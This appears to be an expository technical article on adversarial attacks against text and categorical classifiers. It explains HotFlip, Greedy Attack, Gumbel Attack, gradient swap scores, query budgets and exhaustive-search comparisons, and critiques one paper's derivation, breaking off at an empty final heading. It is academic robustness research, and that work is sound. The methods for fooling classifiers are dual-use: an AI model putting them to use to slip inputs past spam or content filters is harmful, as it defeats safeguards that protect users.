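# Probabilistic frameworks for adversarial examples on discrete inputs, and the tradeoffs they show in attack design

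## Adversarial examples when the input is made of symbols

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The American standards institute NIST (2025) classes making such inputs as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes only the input and not the trained model. Researchers showed in 2004 that spam filters had this weakness, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks. Most work since then has dealt with images.

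Small changes to the input can also fool text classifiers. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that sorts news items by topic. The classifier labeled an item about the Soweto township marking its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism" as World with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P made it label the item Science and Technology with 95% confidence. The first prediction was weak, but a human editor would not reclassify the story because of a typo.

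### Terms

The model under attack, called the *victim classifier*, takes an input x and returns a probability for each label. It predicts the label with the highest probability. An input has d *positions*, and each position holds one *symbol* from a finite set. A symbol can be a word, a character, a token (one of the word fragments into which language models split text) or a category. For the film-review experiments in the journal version of *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020) cut or padded every review to 400 words, so d = 400 and the symbols are words.

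This set-up can also apply to symbols other than language. In *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (2023), Xu, He and colleagues attacked two classifiers of such inputs. One classified records from an intrusion-prevention system, each with 20 positions and 1,103 possible values per position. The other classified gene fragments, each with 60 positions and 5 possible values per position.

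The *budget* k is the largest number of positions the attacker may change. The Hamming distance between two inputs of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ (many papers write it as an L0 distance), so a budget of k confines the attacker to inputs within Hamming distance k of the original. The *candidate set* contains the symbols the attacker allows as replacements at a position. The first version of *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used the 500 most frequent words. A *query* is one evaluation of the victim classifier on one input.

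An attack on x succeeds if the classifier's prediction for the changed input x′ differs from its prediction for x, and the *success rate* is the share of attacked inputs on which this happens. This definition does not use the correct label, so if the classifier was wrong about x, a successful attack might correct the error. For this reason, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, define adversarial examples only for inputs that the model classifies correctly.

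Success rates from different papers can also be based on different criteria. Ebrahimi and colleagues plot theirs against a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, an attack counts only if the classifier gives the wrong label with at least that confidence. Criteria also differ in which wrong labels count. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim at one particular label, from untargeted attacks, which aim at any label other than the original. The definition of success above is for untargeted attacks.

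### The number of possible changes

With a finite stock of symbols and a small budget, the obvious plan is to try everything. Take a review of 400 words, a candidate set of 500 words and k = 2. The attacker can choose the two positions in 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 ways. For each pair there are 500 × 500 = 250,000 ways to fill it. The product is 19.95 billion, or about 20 billion changed reviews, for one original. (The exact figure is slightly lower if some of the review's own words belong to the candidate set.)

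At a thousand queries a second, the attacker would need about 231 days. In general the count is

C(d, k) × mᵏ

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of d, and m is the number of candidates at each. It grows very quickly with k. A third changed word brings the total to about 1.3 quadrillion, and the 231 days become some 42,000 years.

The size of the problem depends heavily on the data. With two changes, each intrusion record used by Xu and colleagues has roughly 231 million variants. Each of their gene fragments has only 28,320, because each position has just four alternatives to its present value, so a computer can try every variant of a fragment. Text is the hard case because it has many positions and many candidates for each.

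### Why a gradient step works for pixels and not for words

An attacker on an image classifier faces far more possible images than this and does not try them one by one. The standard shortcut is the fast gradient sign method, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, write in the form

x* = x + ε · sgn(∇L)

Here L is the loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier's output fits the correct label. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. To raise the loss, the attacker uses only the sign of each rate, brightening the pixel by a small amount ε if the sign is positive and darkening it by ε if the sign is negative. The result is still an image because a pixel's brightness can change slightly.

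A neural text classifier first replaces each word with a list of numbers, its *embedding*. In the experiment of Papernot and colleagues, each embedding had 128 numbers and the dictionary had 10,000 words. The loss is a smooth function of the embedding, so the attacker can compute its gradient. But a small step along the gradient from the embedding of "good" ends at a point in 128-dimensional space that matches no word. The dictionary's embeddings are 10,000 isolated points, and the attacker must end at one of them because the input has to be actual text.

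The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) adds a second difficulty. One can measure the difference between two images by subtracting their pixel values, but it is not clear how to measure the distance between two words or two sentences. An attacker working on text therefore lacks both a direction to move in and an agreed way to tell when a change is too large.

Papernot and colleagues dealt with the missing direction by rounding. At a chosen position, they picked the dictionary word for which the signs of the change in embedding best matched those indicated by the gradient. They repeated this at further positions until the prediction changed. On reviews averaging 71 words, about nine replacements were enough, and the attack eventually succeeded on every review. One altered review begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", with "Excellent" replacing "I". However, the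 attack was tested on the classifier's own training reviews. The classifier labelled all of these correctly but only 78% of unseen reviews, and having memorised its training data to this extent, it is a weak guide to how other classifiers would respond.

### The first-order swap score

A better use of the gradient is to leave the embedding where it is and ask, for every permitted swap, how much the loss would rise if the loss were a straight-line function. For a swap that puts word w in place of the word xᵢ at position i, the estimate is

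score(i, w) = (e(w) − e(xᵢ)) · ∇ᵢL

where e(·) is the embedding of a word, ∇ᵢL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The idea comes from Ebrahimi and colleagues, who wrote it for *one-hot* vectors, lists with a 1 for the symbol present and a 0 for every other symbol. A swap from a to b then puts −1 in one place and +1 in another, and the score is the difference between two entries of the gradient. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the embedding form given here. The two agree, because the embedding is a linear function of the one-hot vector. The attraction is the price. For the 400-word review there are 200,000 single swaps, and an attacker without the score would need a query for each. With it, one run of the classifier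 forwards and one backwards (to compute the gradient) supply estimates for all of them.

However, these gradient-based scores are only estimates. The gradient describes the loss near the current embedding, but a swap moves to another point that may be far away, and the loss can curve in between. The attacker also cannot safely add the scores of two swaps, because the first swap changes the gradient on which the second score depends. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recompute the gradient after each change in their main attack.

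The estimate is rough in practice. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) compared the ranking of swaps by score with their true ranking. The swap with the best score was truly the best only 9% of the time, and it was among the true top ten 58% of the time. These figures are for document search engines, and those for classifiers may well differ. But they suggest that the score is good for making a shortlist and poor for choosing the best swap, which fits what attackers now do. The attack in *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of the robustness of language models, uses the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens for a position and then evaluates those replacements directly.

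### Levels of access

The swap score requires gradients, and not every attacker can get them. Three levels of access matter here.

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute gradients. This is the *white-box* setting, which NIST defines more broadly as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. NIST acknowledges that this assumption is very strong but justifies it as a way to test a system against the worst case.

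At the next level the attacker can only submit inputs and receive output probabilities. The attacker can still use these probabilities to build an attack gradually. Suppose changing a word leaves the prediction at "positive" but lowers its probability from 0.95 to 0.70. The attack has not succeeded yet, but the attacker has learned that the change is worth keeping.

At the lowest level of access, the classifier returns only its label, so an attacker can't tell from the output whether a failed attempt came close. The term *black-box* covers both this level and the one above it, but many black-box attacks on text need the probabilities, which this level doesn't provide.

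The experiments in *HotFlip* do not establish how much gradients help an attack, because they compare the white-box attack with a weak black-box one that tried random character changes. The white-box attack clearly did better, fooling the news classifier on more than 90% of items, even at the 0.9 confidence threshold, while changing at most a tenth of the characters. A black-box attack that made intelligent use of the output probabilities would have been a fairer comparison.

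The levels of access also overlap. An attacker who sees only labels can compute gradients on a different model, build adversarial examples there and submit them to the victim model, as Guo and colleagues do. This works to the extent that different models make the same mistakes, a property called *transferability*.

### Small changes and harmless changes

For images, a small distance is a tolerable proxy for whether a person would still give the picture its original label, because nobody will see a difference if each pixel changes only very slightly. The budget k serves the same purpose for symbols, but much less well.

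A single edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as Guo and colleagues show by inserting the word "not". Hamming distance counts replacements, not insertions, but a replacement can also reverse the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie". A classifier that then changes its prediction from positive to negative is correct, but the definition of success counts the change as a successful attack.

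So success within budget is not enough. A changed input is a *valid* example if people would still give it the original label, and a *natural* one if it also reads like ordinary text. An example can be valid without being natural. Most readers would still take "Excellent wouldn't rent this one" as a complaint, but nobody would write it. A budget can also exclude faithful changes, since a review with six words replaced by close synonyms may be closer in meaning to the original than one with a single "not" added.

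The same worry applies outside language, where it is harder to check. Xu and colleagues justify limiting the number of changes partly by noting that only a few nucleotides mutate in genetic data. But if a mutation removes the feature the classifier is supposed to detect, the new prediction is correct, and a lay reader cannot tell this from the sequence.

Attackers on text usually respond by narrowing the set of candidate replacements, which can greatly reduce the number of adversarial examples they find. When Ebrahimi and colleagues moved from characters to words, they allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common function words. They found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly. The 2% is not directly comparable with the 90% from the character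 experiment, which used a different classifier and different data, but it does show that a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which replacements the attacker allowed.

### Four ways to attack

In *search*, the attacker tries changes to a given input, guided by queries or gradients, and keeps those that work best. In an *optimised distribution*, a table of probabilities for the symbols at each position replaces the single changed input, and the attacker adjusts the table by gradient until inputs drawn from it fool the classifier. A *trained generator* is a second model that learns from many inputs which changes to make, and can then change a new input without a new search. In *sampling from a target distribution*, the attacker uses a formula that assigns high probability to changed inputs that both fool the classifier and read well, and draws from this distribution with a random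 walk known as a Markov chain.

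## Attack success as a random variable

Search works on one changed input at a time, while the other three attack methods work with probability distributions over changed inputs. Yang and colleagues set up a framework that covers both. The attacker randomly draws which positions to change and which symbols to write there, and tries to find the distributions whose draws are most likely to fool the classifier.

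### The success variable

The success variable Ỹ equals 1 if the changed input x′ succeeds as an attack on x and 0 if it fails. The attacker wants to maximise P(Ỹ = 1 | x′, x), the probability of success given both inputs.

For a fixed classifier, this probability is always 0 or 1 because the same input always gets the same label. In the earlier example, lowering the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.70 leaves Ỹ at 0, as if the attacker had done nothing.

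In practice the attacks need a smoother measure of success, which the classifier's output probabilities provide. One minus the probability of the original label is the obvious choice, and it rises from 0.05 to 0.30 in the example. The paper still writes P(Ỹ = 1), but its trained attack maximises the logarithm of this quantity by gradient, which would not work if the quantity jumped between 0 and 1. Chen, a co-author of the paper, writes in *Towards Interpretability and Robustness of Machine Learning Models* (2019) that both of its attacks assume an attacker who sees the output probabilities.

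When there are more than two labels, the stand-in can be higher for a failed attack than for a successful one. For example, suppose one change to an article leaves a four-topic news classifier with a probability of 0.40 for the original topic and 0.20 for each of the others. The attack fails because the original topic is still the most likely, but the stand-in is 0.60. Another change leaves the original topic at 0.45 and raises a rival to 0.55. This attack succeeds, but the stand-in is only 0.55, so an attacker who maximizes the stand-in would choose the first change.

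### Masking first, replacing second

The framework splits an attack into two stages. It uses a *reference symbol* w₀, which is assumed to contribute nothing to the classification. For text, the suggested choice is the padding symbol that fills up short inputs. *Masking* a position means replacing its symbol with w₀.

In the masking stage, the attacker looks for the set of at most k positions whose masking is most likely to change the label. In the replacement stage, the attacker looks for the symbols from the candidate set that are most likely to change the label when placed in those positions.

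The split greatly reduces the number of queries when k is small. For a review of 400 words, with 500 candidates per word and k = 2, there are 80,201 ways to mask at most two words and then 250,000 ways to fill the chosen pair. That makes about 330,000 queries instead of 20 billion, or five and a half minutes instead of 231 days at a thousand queries a second. With k = 5, however, the replacement stage alone has about 31 trillion options, which would take nearly a thousand years. Yang and colleagues rightly call both stages intractable in general.

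The split can also miss good attacks, because the best word to remove may not be in the position where a new word would do the most damage. One of their successful attacks on a favourable review replaced "unique" and "and", with "clichd" (for "clichéd") taking the place of "and". That second replacement adds criticism to the review, even though removing "and" takes away no praise.

The split loses nothing when a two-label classifier adds up one weight per word, w₀ has weight zero, and every position has the same candidates. Masking a word then removes its weight, and replacing it also adds the weight of the most damaging candidate. That added weight is the same at every position, so both operations rank the positions identically. The rankings can differ once each position has its own candidates, as in the journal version's search attack on words, which allows only replacements whose embeddings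 are close to the original word's. Masking a word of strong praise might then have the largest effect, while replacing it has little effect because all its candidates are words of praise too.

The assumption about w₀ is also questionable. The film-review classifier processes three neighbouring words at a time, so a gap in mid-sentence alters every group of three that contains it. Padding normally sits at one end of a review, so a classifier trained on such reviews has had few examples with gaps in the middle. The effect of masking a word therefore reflects both the loss of the word and the unfamiliar gap. Some categorical data may have no neutral symbol at all, such as records in which every field must hold a meaningful value.

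### A random mask

To make the masking stage more tractable, Yang and colleagues replace the choice of positions by a random mask G. This is a list of d zeros and ones in which a 1 marks a position to mask. Write φ(x, G) for the input x with those positions masked. The attacker now looks for the distribution of G, given x, that maximises

E[ P(Ỹ = 1 | φ(x, G), x) ]

which is the expected success of a mask drawn at random. (The paper also averages over inputs. If every input can have its own distribution, this makes no difference to the best choice for any one of them.)

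Choosing the mask at random lets the attacker make small adjustments that discrete inputs otherwise rule out, because probabilities, unlike masks, can change by small amounts. It does not make the attack any stronger. The average success over masks can't exceed the success of the best mask, so an attacker who knew the best mask would use it every time.

A fully general distribution over the 80,201 possible masks would have 80,200 free probabilities, which is too many to handle. Yang and colleagues therefore build G from k independent draws, G¹ to Gᵏ, each of which picks a single position from the same distribution p = (p₁, …, p_d). G has a 1 at every position picked at least once. For the 400-word review, this leaves 399 free probabilities.

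Two draws can land on the same position, in which case the attacker masks only one word. For example, if k = 2 and the distribution over "this was a good movie" gives 0.75 to "good", 0.10 to "movie" and 0.05 to each of the other three words, the chance that both draws pick the same word is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.58. The attacker therefore uses only half the budget more often than not. Overlaps are rare when p is spread evenly over 400 words, but optimising p is meant to concentrate it, which makes overlaps more likely.

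The 2018 preprint defined G as having exactly k ones, which independent draws cannot guarantee, and the journal version says at most k.

The construction comes from work on explaining predictions. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), two of whom also co-wrote the attack paper, trained a model to pick the k words of a review that best account for a classifier's prediction. They too drew k times and discarded repeats, because this scheme is easier to approximate with a relaxation. The relaxation replaces the discrete picks with vectors of weights so that the explainer, or the attacker, can compute gradients.

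Xie and Ermon (2019), in *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations*, give an example where repeated draws do harm. The explainer could select up to ten words from the six-word review "read the book forget the movie", but because of repeats it left some out. The classifier's confidence fell from 0.93 on the full review to 0.52 on the selected words. Xie and Ermon instead draw without replacement, removing each position once it has been drawn and rescaling the remaining probabilities. On film reviews, this raised the share of predictions that stayed the same when the classifier saw only the ten selected words from 90.7% to 91.7%, so the repeats had done little harm on average.

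After finding p, the attacker selects the k most probable positions instead of drawing positions at random. This *top-k step* always gives k different positions, but the attacker optimised p for random draws. A distribution that does well under random draws does not necessarily give the best k positions the highest probabilities.

### Random replacements

The replacement stage has its own random variable H, with one row for each position. Each row specifies one symbol from the candidate set. The attacker writes the specified symbols at the k chosen positions and leaves every other position unchanged. As before, the attacker aims to maximise expected success, now over the distribution of H, and finally removes the randomness by writing the most probable symbol at each chosen position.

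With 400 positions and 500 candidates, a separate distribution for every row takes 200,000 probabilities. The preprint requires independent rows from the outset, which makes the distribution of H a *product distribution*. The journal version requires this only for the trained attack.

For a single input, independence does not weaken the attack, even though the best word at one position can depend on the word at another. The attacker can put all the probability in each row of H on one symbol, and so produce any combination of words with certainty, including the best one. This is possible because each row has its own distribution. The draws behind G all share one distribution, and this difference matters a good deal.

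### Why rank positions one at a time

Even with k draws from one distribution, evaluating the expected success exactly means summing over dᵏ outcomes. Yang and colleagues get round this with a lower bound. Fix an input x and let sᵢ be the success probability when the attacker masks position i alone. Splitting the expected success by the outcome of the first draw gives

E[success] = Σᵢ pᵢ · E[success | first draw picks i]

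Now consider the remaining draws. Whatever position i the first draw has picked, they could all pick i again. The attacker would then mask i alone and succeed with probability sᵢ. The best way to arrange the remaining draws is at least as good as this one, so the paper concludes that

max E[success] ≥ max over p of Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ

According to the paper, the right-hand side is largest when each pᵢ is proportional to sᵢ. The paper's search method, *Greedy Attack*, therefore masks each position alone, sorts the positions by success probability, and keeps the top k.

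The same argument applies to replacements. Let tⱼ be the success probability when the attacker writes candidate wⱼ at the first chosen position, and let qⱼ be the probability that H picks wⱼ there. The lower bound is the largest value of Σⱼ qⱼ tⱼ, and the paper sets qⱼ proportional to tⱼ. The attacker therefore tries each candidate at that position, keeps the best, and does the same at the other chosen positions.

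### Checking the argument

The checks in this part are not in the paper. They show that the ranking rule has much less support than the derivation suggests, though they do not refute it.

Putting all the weight on the highest-scoring position maximises the bound, because the sum Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ is a weighted average of the scores. Weights proportional to the scores give a lower value. With scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they give 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, while putting all the weight on the first position gives 0.6. Proportional weights would maximise a different objective, such as Σᵢ sᵢ log pᵢ, which penalises the attacker for giving any useful position a probability near zero.

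Greedy Attack is unaffected, because it uses only the order of the positions, and proportional weights preserve the order of the scores. But the true maximum selects the position with the highest score and gives zero to all the others, without ranking them. The bound therefore justifies only the first pick. The other k − 1 depend on the assumption that positions that matter individually also matter together.

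The derivation of the bound also contains a faulty step. The paper defines the draws as independent but then lets the later draws depend on where the first one landed. The derivation relies on the resulting value being a lower bound on what independent draws achieve, but it is not one, because an attacker who can adapt the later draws to the first might do better than one who can't.

The final inequality has a simpler proof. If p puts all its probability on the position with the highest score, every draw picks that position and the attacker masks it alone. The expected success then equals the highest sᵢ, which is also the largest possible value of Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ. Chen's thesis repeats the original derivation, including the faulty step.

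The bound for replacements needs a condition that the paper does not state. Repeated draws let the attacker leave other positions untouched in the masking stage, but in the replacement stage every chosen position must receive a symbol from the candidate set. If the attacker tries a word at one position while the others keep their original words, the result is a legitimate outcome of H only if the candidate set contains those original words. (If the others stay masked during the trial, the set must contain w₀.) A set of words within some distance of the original contains the original, since its distance from itself is zero. In an attack on characters, the full alphabet also contains the originals, but a list of the 500 most frequent words often omits some of the original words.

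In the 2018 preprint, Yang and colleagues approximate the expected success after a first draw of i as 1 − sᵢ, where the journal version has sᵢ. Taken literally, the preprint's formula favours the positions whose masking is least likely to change the label. This looks like a slip, since the preprint's own algorithm ranks by sᵢ. The reversed term also appears in an optional part of the training objective for positions, but the reported experiments did not use that part. The journal version replaced the approximation with a bound, which readers can at least check.

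### When single-word scores are enough

For a two-label classifier that sums one weight per word, ranking by single-word scores finds the best k positions to mask, because the total effect is the sum of the individual effects. When words interact, this ranking can miss the best set.

One kind of interaction is redundancy. Suppose a negative review calls a film "a waste of time" and later "boring". Masking either "waste" or "time" breaks the phrase, so both words may get high scores. But masking both does little more than masking one, so the attacker would do better to mask "waste" and "boring". Ranking by single-word scores can't reveal this, because each score is computed with only one word masked.

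An attacker can handle redundancy by changing one position at a time and rescoring the remaining positions after each change. *Discrete adversarial attacks and submodular optimization with applications to text classification* gives conditions under which this type of greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value of the attack's objective. The key condition is *submodularity*, which means that a change never helps more after other changes than it would have helped before them. The paper proves submodularity for some neural text classifiers under simplifying assumptions. The guarantee does not apply to a single ranking made at the start, as the "waste of time" example shows.

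### Two words that matter only together

The opposite kind of interaction is harder to handle. Suppose a review contains two words of strong praise, "excellent" and "wonderful", either of which is enough to keep the label positive. The label flips only if the attacker masks both. This violates submodularity, because masking "wonderful" has no effect on the label by itself but flips it once "excellent" is masked.

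Every single-word score is now zero, and so is the lower bound. Proportional weights are undefined because they require dividing zero by zero. All 400 words tie in the ranking, and a pair chosen at random from the review is the right one with probability 1 in 79,800.

The smooth stand-in may reveal a word's importance even when masking the word doesn't change the label. If masking "excellent" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.97, the word will rise in the ranking. But masking a word may not change the output at all. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a small network whose output stops growing once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is also zero there, so an attacker with full access to the network learns no more from it than from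 masking single words.

Optimising the expected success without the bound only partly solves the problem. The attacker succeeds if one draw picks "excellent" and the other picks "wonderful", which happens with probability 2 · p₁ · p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two words. This probability reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both words have probability 0.5. In the other half of cases, both draws pick the same word and the attack fails. An attacker who could adapt the second draw to the first would succeed every time, so the example is also a counterexample to the faulty step in the derivation.

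If k words must all go and the attacker has k draws, the best expected success is

k! / kᵏ

because there are k! orders in which the draws can cover the k words, and each order has probability 1/kᵏ. This is 0.22 for three words and under 0.04 for five. Spare draws help a lot: with five draws for the same two words, the expected success can reach 0.94.

The low ceiling does not matter as long as the right words have the highest probabilities. When "excellent" and "wonderful" each have probability one half, the top-k step masks both and always succeeds. The difficulty is reaching that distribution. If p starts out uniform over 400 words, two draws select the pair about once in 80,000 attempts, so an attacker who relies on trial draws and sees only success or failure gains nothing over trying every pair.

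The ceiling can also lead the attacker to choose the wrong words. In the classifier with four topics, suppose that masking one word lowers the original topic's probability to 0.40, so the stand-in is 0.60 but the label stays the same. Masking either of two other words alone has no effect, but masking both flips the label with near certainty, and no other mask adds anything. Under two draws from one distribution, putting all the weight on the single word scores 0.60, while the pair can't score above 0.50 and no mixture of the two options beats 0.60. The optimal distribution therefore puts all its weight on the word that fails to flip the label, and the top-k step chooses the second word more or less arbitrarily.

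The problem is that every draw has the same distribution. If each draw had its own, one could always give "excellent" and the other "wonderful", just as symbols are chosen separately for each row of H, and the expected success would be 1. Xie and Ermon's sampling without replacement has the same effect here, because once "excellent" is removed, only "wonderful" can be drawn next. It also needs no more free probabilities than the original scheme.

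Some evidence suggests that identical draws can handle milder interactions. Chen and colleagues tested their explainer on artificial data with ten inputs, where the label depended on the product of two inputs and neither was informative alone. Of the methods they compared, theirs was among the three best at finding the pair. However, setting either of the two inputs to zero makes the product zero, which usually changes the label probabilities. A method that examines one record at a time can therefore detect each input's effect separately, which is impossible in the example with "excellent" and "wonderful".

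### Where, what and how much computation

The derivation is weaker than it looks, but the framework doesn't depend on it. The framework remains useful because it separates choosing where to change an input from choosing what to write there, so an attacker can decide how much computation to use for each.

The methods that Yang and colleagues used for comparison divide their effort differently between choosing positions and choosing words. Their version of the attack by Papernot and colleagues picks positions at random and puts all its effort into choosing words. Delete-1 Score masks each position in turn to find the ones that matter most, then leaves those masked. Greedy Attack searches for both positions and words, which takes about 1,400 queries for the 400-word review with two changes and 500 candidates. *Gumbel Attack*, the paper's trained generator, is trained in advance and needs no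 queries when it attacks a new input.

An attacker who suspects that two words matter only together can instead mask all 79,800 pairs and then choose the replacements one position at a time. This takes about 80,800 queries in total, nearly sixty times as many as Greedy Attack, but it would find "excellent" and "wonderful".

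## Exhaustive search and its cheaper substitutes

Exhaustive search runs the victim classifier on every input the attack rules allow, which covers every choice of at most k positions and every way to fill them from the candidate set. If it finds no adversarial example, none exists among those inputs. A search that skips some of them cannot establish this, because the only adversarial example may be one it skipped. Exhaustive search also finds the strongest attack, so where it is computationally feasible, researchers can use it to measure how much the faster methods miss.

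### What a cheaper search misses

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, compared exhaustive search with HotFlip, the gradient-guided attack of Ebrahimi and colleagues. They kept the number of variants small by allowing only one replacement for each character, a neighbouring key on an American keyboard. The sentence "you 've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so there are 26 ways to mistype one letter, 325 ways to mistype two and 2,600 ways to mistype three, for a total of 2,951 variants. The largest set for any test sentence had about 1.4 million. In a word-level experiment, the replacements were synonyms from a paraphrase database, and no sentence had more than 5,136 variants with up to three changes.

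The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each classifier labelled correctly with no attack, under HotFlip, and under exhaustive search. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of breakable inputs that HotFlip broke.

| Data and changes allowed | Training | No attack | HotFlip | Exhaustive | Share HotFlip found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 3 typos | ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 62% |
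| Film reviews, 3 typos | adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 8% |
| Film reviews, 3 synonyms | ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 90% |
| Film reviews, 3 synonyms | adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 79% |
| News, 2 typos | ordinary | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 | 58% |
| News, 2 typos | adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 | 56% |

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Here HotFlip supplied those inputs, so the classifier learned to resist the same search that was later used to test it. Three typos could still make the second classifier in the table mislabel most of the sentences it had labelled correctly. HotFlip lowered its accuracy only from 79.0% to 74.9%, so a test with HotFlip alone might have made it look robust. One of the changes HotFlip missed turns "seen" into "sern", which changes the classifier's label for the "million times" sentence from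 negative to positive.

HotFlip came closest to matching exhaustive search on synonyms, where exhaustive search takes only a few thousand queries anyway. The classifiers also had only one convolutional layer, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. For larger models too, a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, especially if the classifier was trained against that attack.

Huang and colleagues also used interval bounds, which can prove without enumeration that no adversarial example exists. The method encloses all the changed inputs in one region and computes, layer by layer, how high or low each of the classifier's scores could go within it. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest, no change in the set can succeed. This takes the equivalent of two runs of the classifier, however many variants there are. But the bounds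 can be loose, so a failure to prove robustness does not mean that an attack exists. The method worked well only on classifiers trained to have tight bounds. On the typo task, such a classifier was right 74.2% of the time with no attack and 73.1% under both HotFlip and exhaustive search.

Enumeration became impractical at four typos or six synonyms for the film reviews, and at three typos for the news items. A general shortcut is unlikely, because *Discrete adversarial attacks and submodular optimization with applications to text classification* proves that finding the best attack is NP-hard. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly W. The input to the classifier has one position for each number. At each position the attacker either keeps a word worth that number or swaps in a word worth zero, and the classifier's score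 for the target label is highest when the total is W. A fast method that always found the best attack would therefore also solve subset-sum quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

That argument holds only if the budget is as large as the input. With k fixed at 2, the number of variants grows only with the square of the input's length, and the obstacle to exhaustive search is simply how many variants there are.

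### Greedy Attack step by step

Yang and colleagues replace the enumeration with two short rounds of queries:

1. Mask each of the d positions in turn, with all the others intact, and record the success probability.
2. Keep the k positions with the highest values.
3. At the first of these positions, try every symbol in the candidate set and write in the one with the highest success probability.
4. Leave that symbol in place and do the same at the next position, until all k positions have new symbols.

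The masking takes d queries, and the replacements take k times the size of the candidate set. For the 400-word review in the opening count, two changes take 400 + 2 × 500 = 1,400 queries instead of 20 billion, and five changes take only 2,900. With the 69-symbol alphabet of the character experiment, five changes to a 280-character news item would take 625 queries.

Step 4 keeps the earlier symbols in place, so the attacker accounts for the first new word when choosing the second. But the attacker chooses the positions before trying any replacement, and doesn't adjust them afterward.

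Yang and colleagues tested the attack on three classifiers that were typical of 2018 but are small by current standards. A convolutional network with about 351,000 parameters classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. An LSTM, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary, sorted Yahoo! Answers questions into ten topics. A convolutional network that processes text as individual characters sorted AG's News items into four topics.

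Greedy Attack had the highest success rate on all three datasets. In the 2018 version, changing two words cut the film-review classifier's accuracy by 75%. On the news items, changing five characters reduced the character model's accuracy to the level of random guessing, which is 25% for four equally common topics. Accuracy in these tests means agreement with the classifier's original predictions. The Yahoo! Answers model labelled only 71% of its test questions correctly, so many of the predictions the attack changed may already have been wrong.

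The competing methods included Delete-1 Score, which only masks words, and DeepWordBug, which scores a word by combining its effect given the preceding words with its effect given the following words. They also included gradient methods such as Saliency-FGSM, which picks the positions with the largest gradients and chooses the new words by the sign-matching rule of Papernot and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues tested four of the methods on a sample of film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, increasing the number of changed words until the prediction flipped. Greedy Attack needed 2.1 words on average, Saliency-FGSM 9.2, Delete-1 Score 18.2 and DeepWordBug 25.8.

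The comparison with Delete-1 Score is the most informative because both methods rank positions by masking them one at a time, so the difference between 2 words and 18 must come from the replacement stage. Delete-1 Score can only remove praise from a review, while Greedy Attack can also add criticism. In one successful attack, it replaced "fantastic" with "unconvincing" in a description of the cast, even though the journal version allowed only words with similar embeddings. Some of Greedy Attack's advantage therefore comes from changing the review's meaning.

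### Diminishing returns

Choosing changes one at a time works well if the changes do not depend much on each other. Submodularity, the earlier condition that a change never helps more after other changes than before them, makes this precise. Let f(S) be the largest gain in the attack's objective that the attacker can achieve by changing only the positions in a set S. Adding a position to S never lowers f, because the attacker can leave the extra position alone. The function f is submodular if, whenever T contains S and position i lies outside T,

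f(S + i) − f(S) ≥ f(T + i) − f(T)

Under this condition, a greedy search that rescores every position after each pick has a guarantee. Let F be the gain from the best k positions, and suppose the search has so far reached some smaller gain. Adding all k of the best positions would close the gap to F. Diminishing returns imply that their separate contributions, each measured from where the search now stands, add up to at least that gap. One of them must therefore close at least 1/k of it, and the search picks a position that does at least as well. After k picks the remaining gap is at most

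(1 − 1/k)ᵏ × F

which is 25% of F for two picks and 33% for five. It never exceeds F/e, or about 37%, and this is where the guarantee of 1 − 1/e, about 63%, comes from.

A search that is guaranteed a certain share of the best attack's gain can still succeed on a smaller share of inputs. Suppose a two-label classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95, and the best attack lowers it by 0.60, to 0.35, which flips the label. A search that achieves 63% of this gain lowers the probability only to 0.57, so the label stays positive and the attack fails.

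The guarantee also requires more queries than it appears to, because calculating f(S) means finding the best combination of words for all the positions in S. In a 400-word review, the second pick requires comparing 399 pairs of positions with 250,000 fillings each, which takes about 100 million queries. Practical greedy searches keep the first new word fixed and try only the second, which takes 199,500 queries at this step, but the proof above does not cover this shortcut.

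### Which classifiers have diminishing returns

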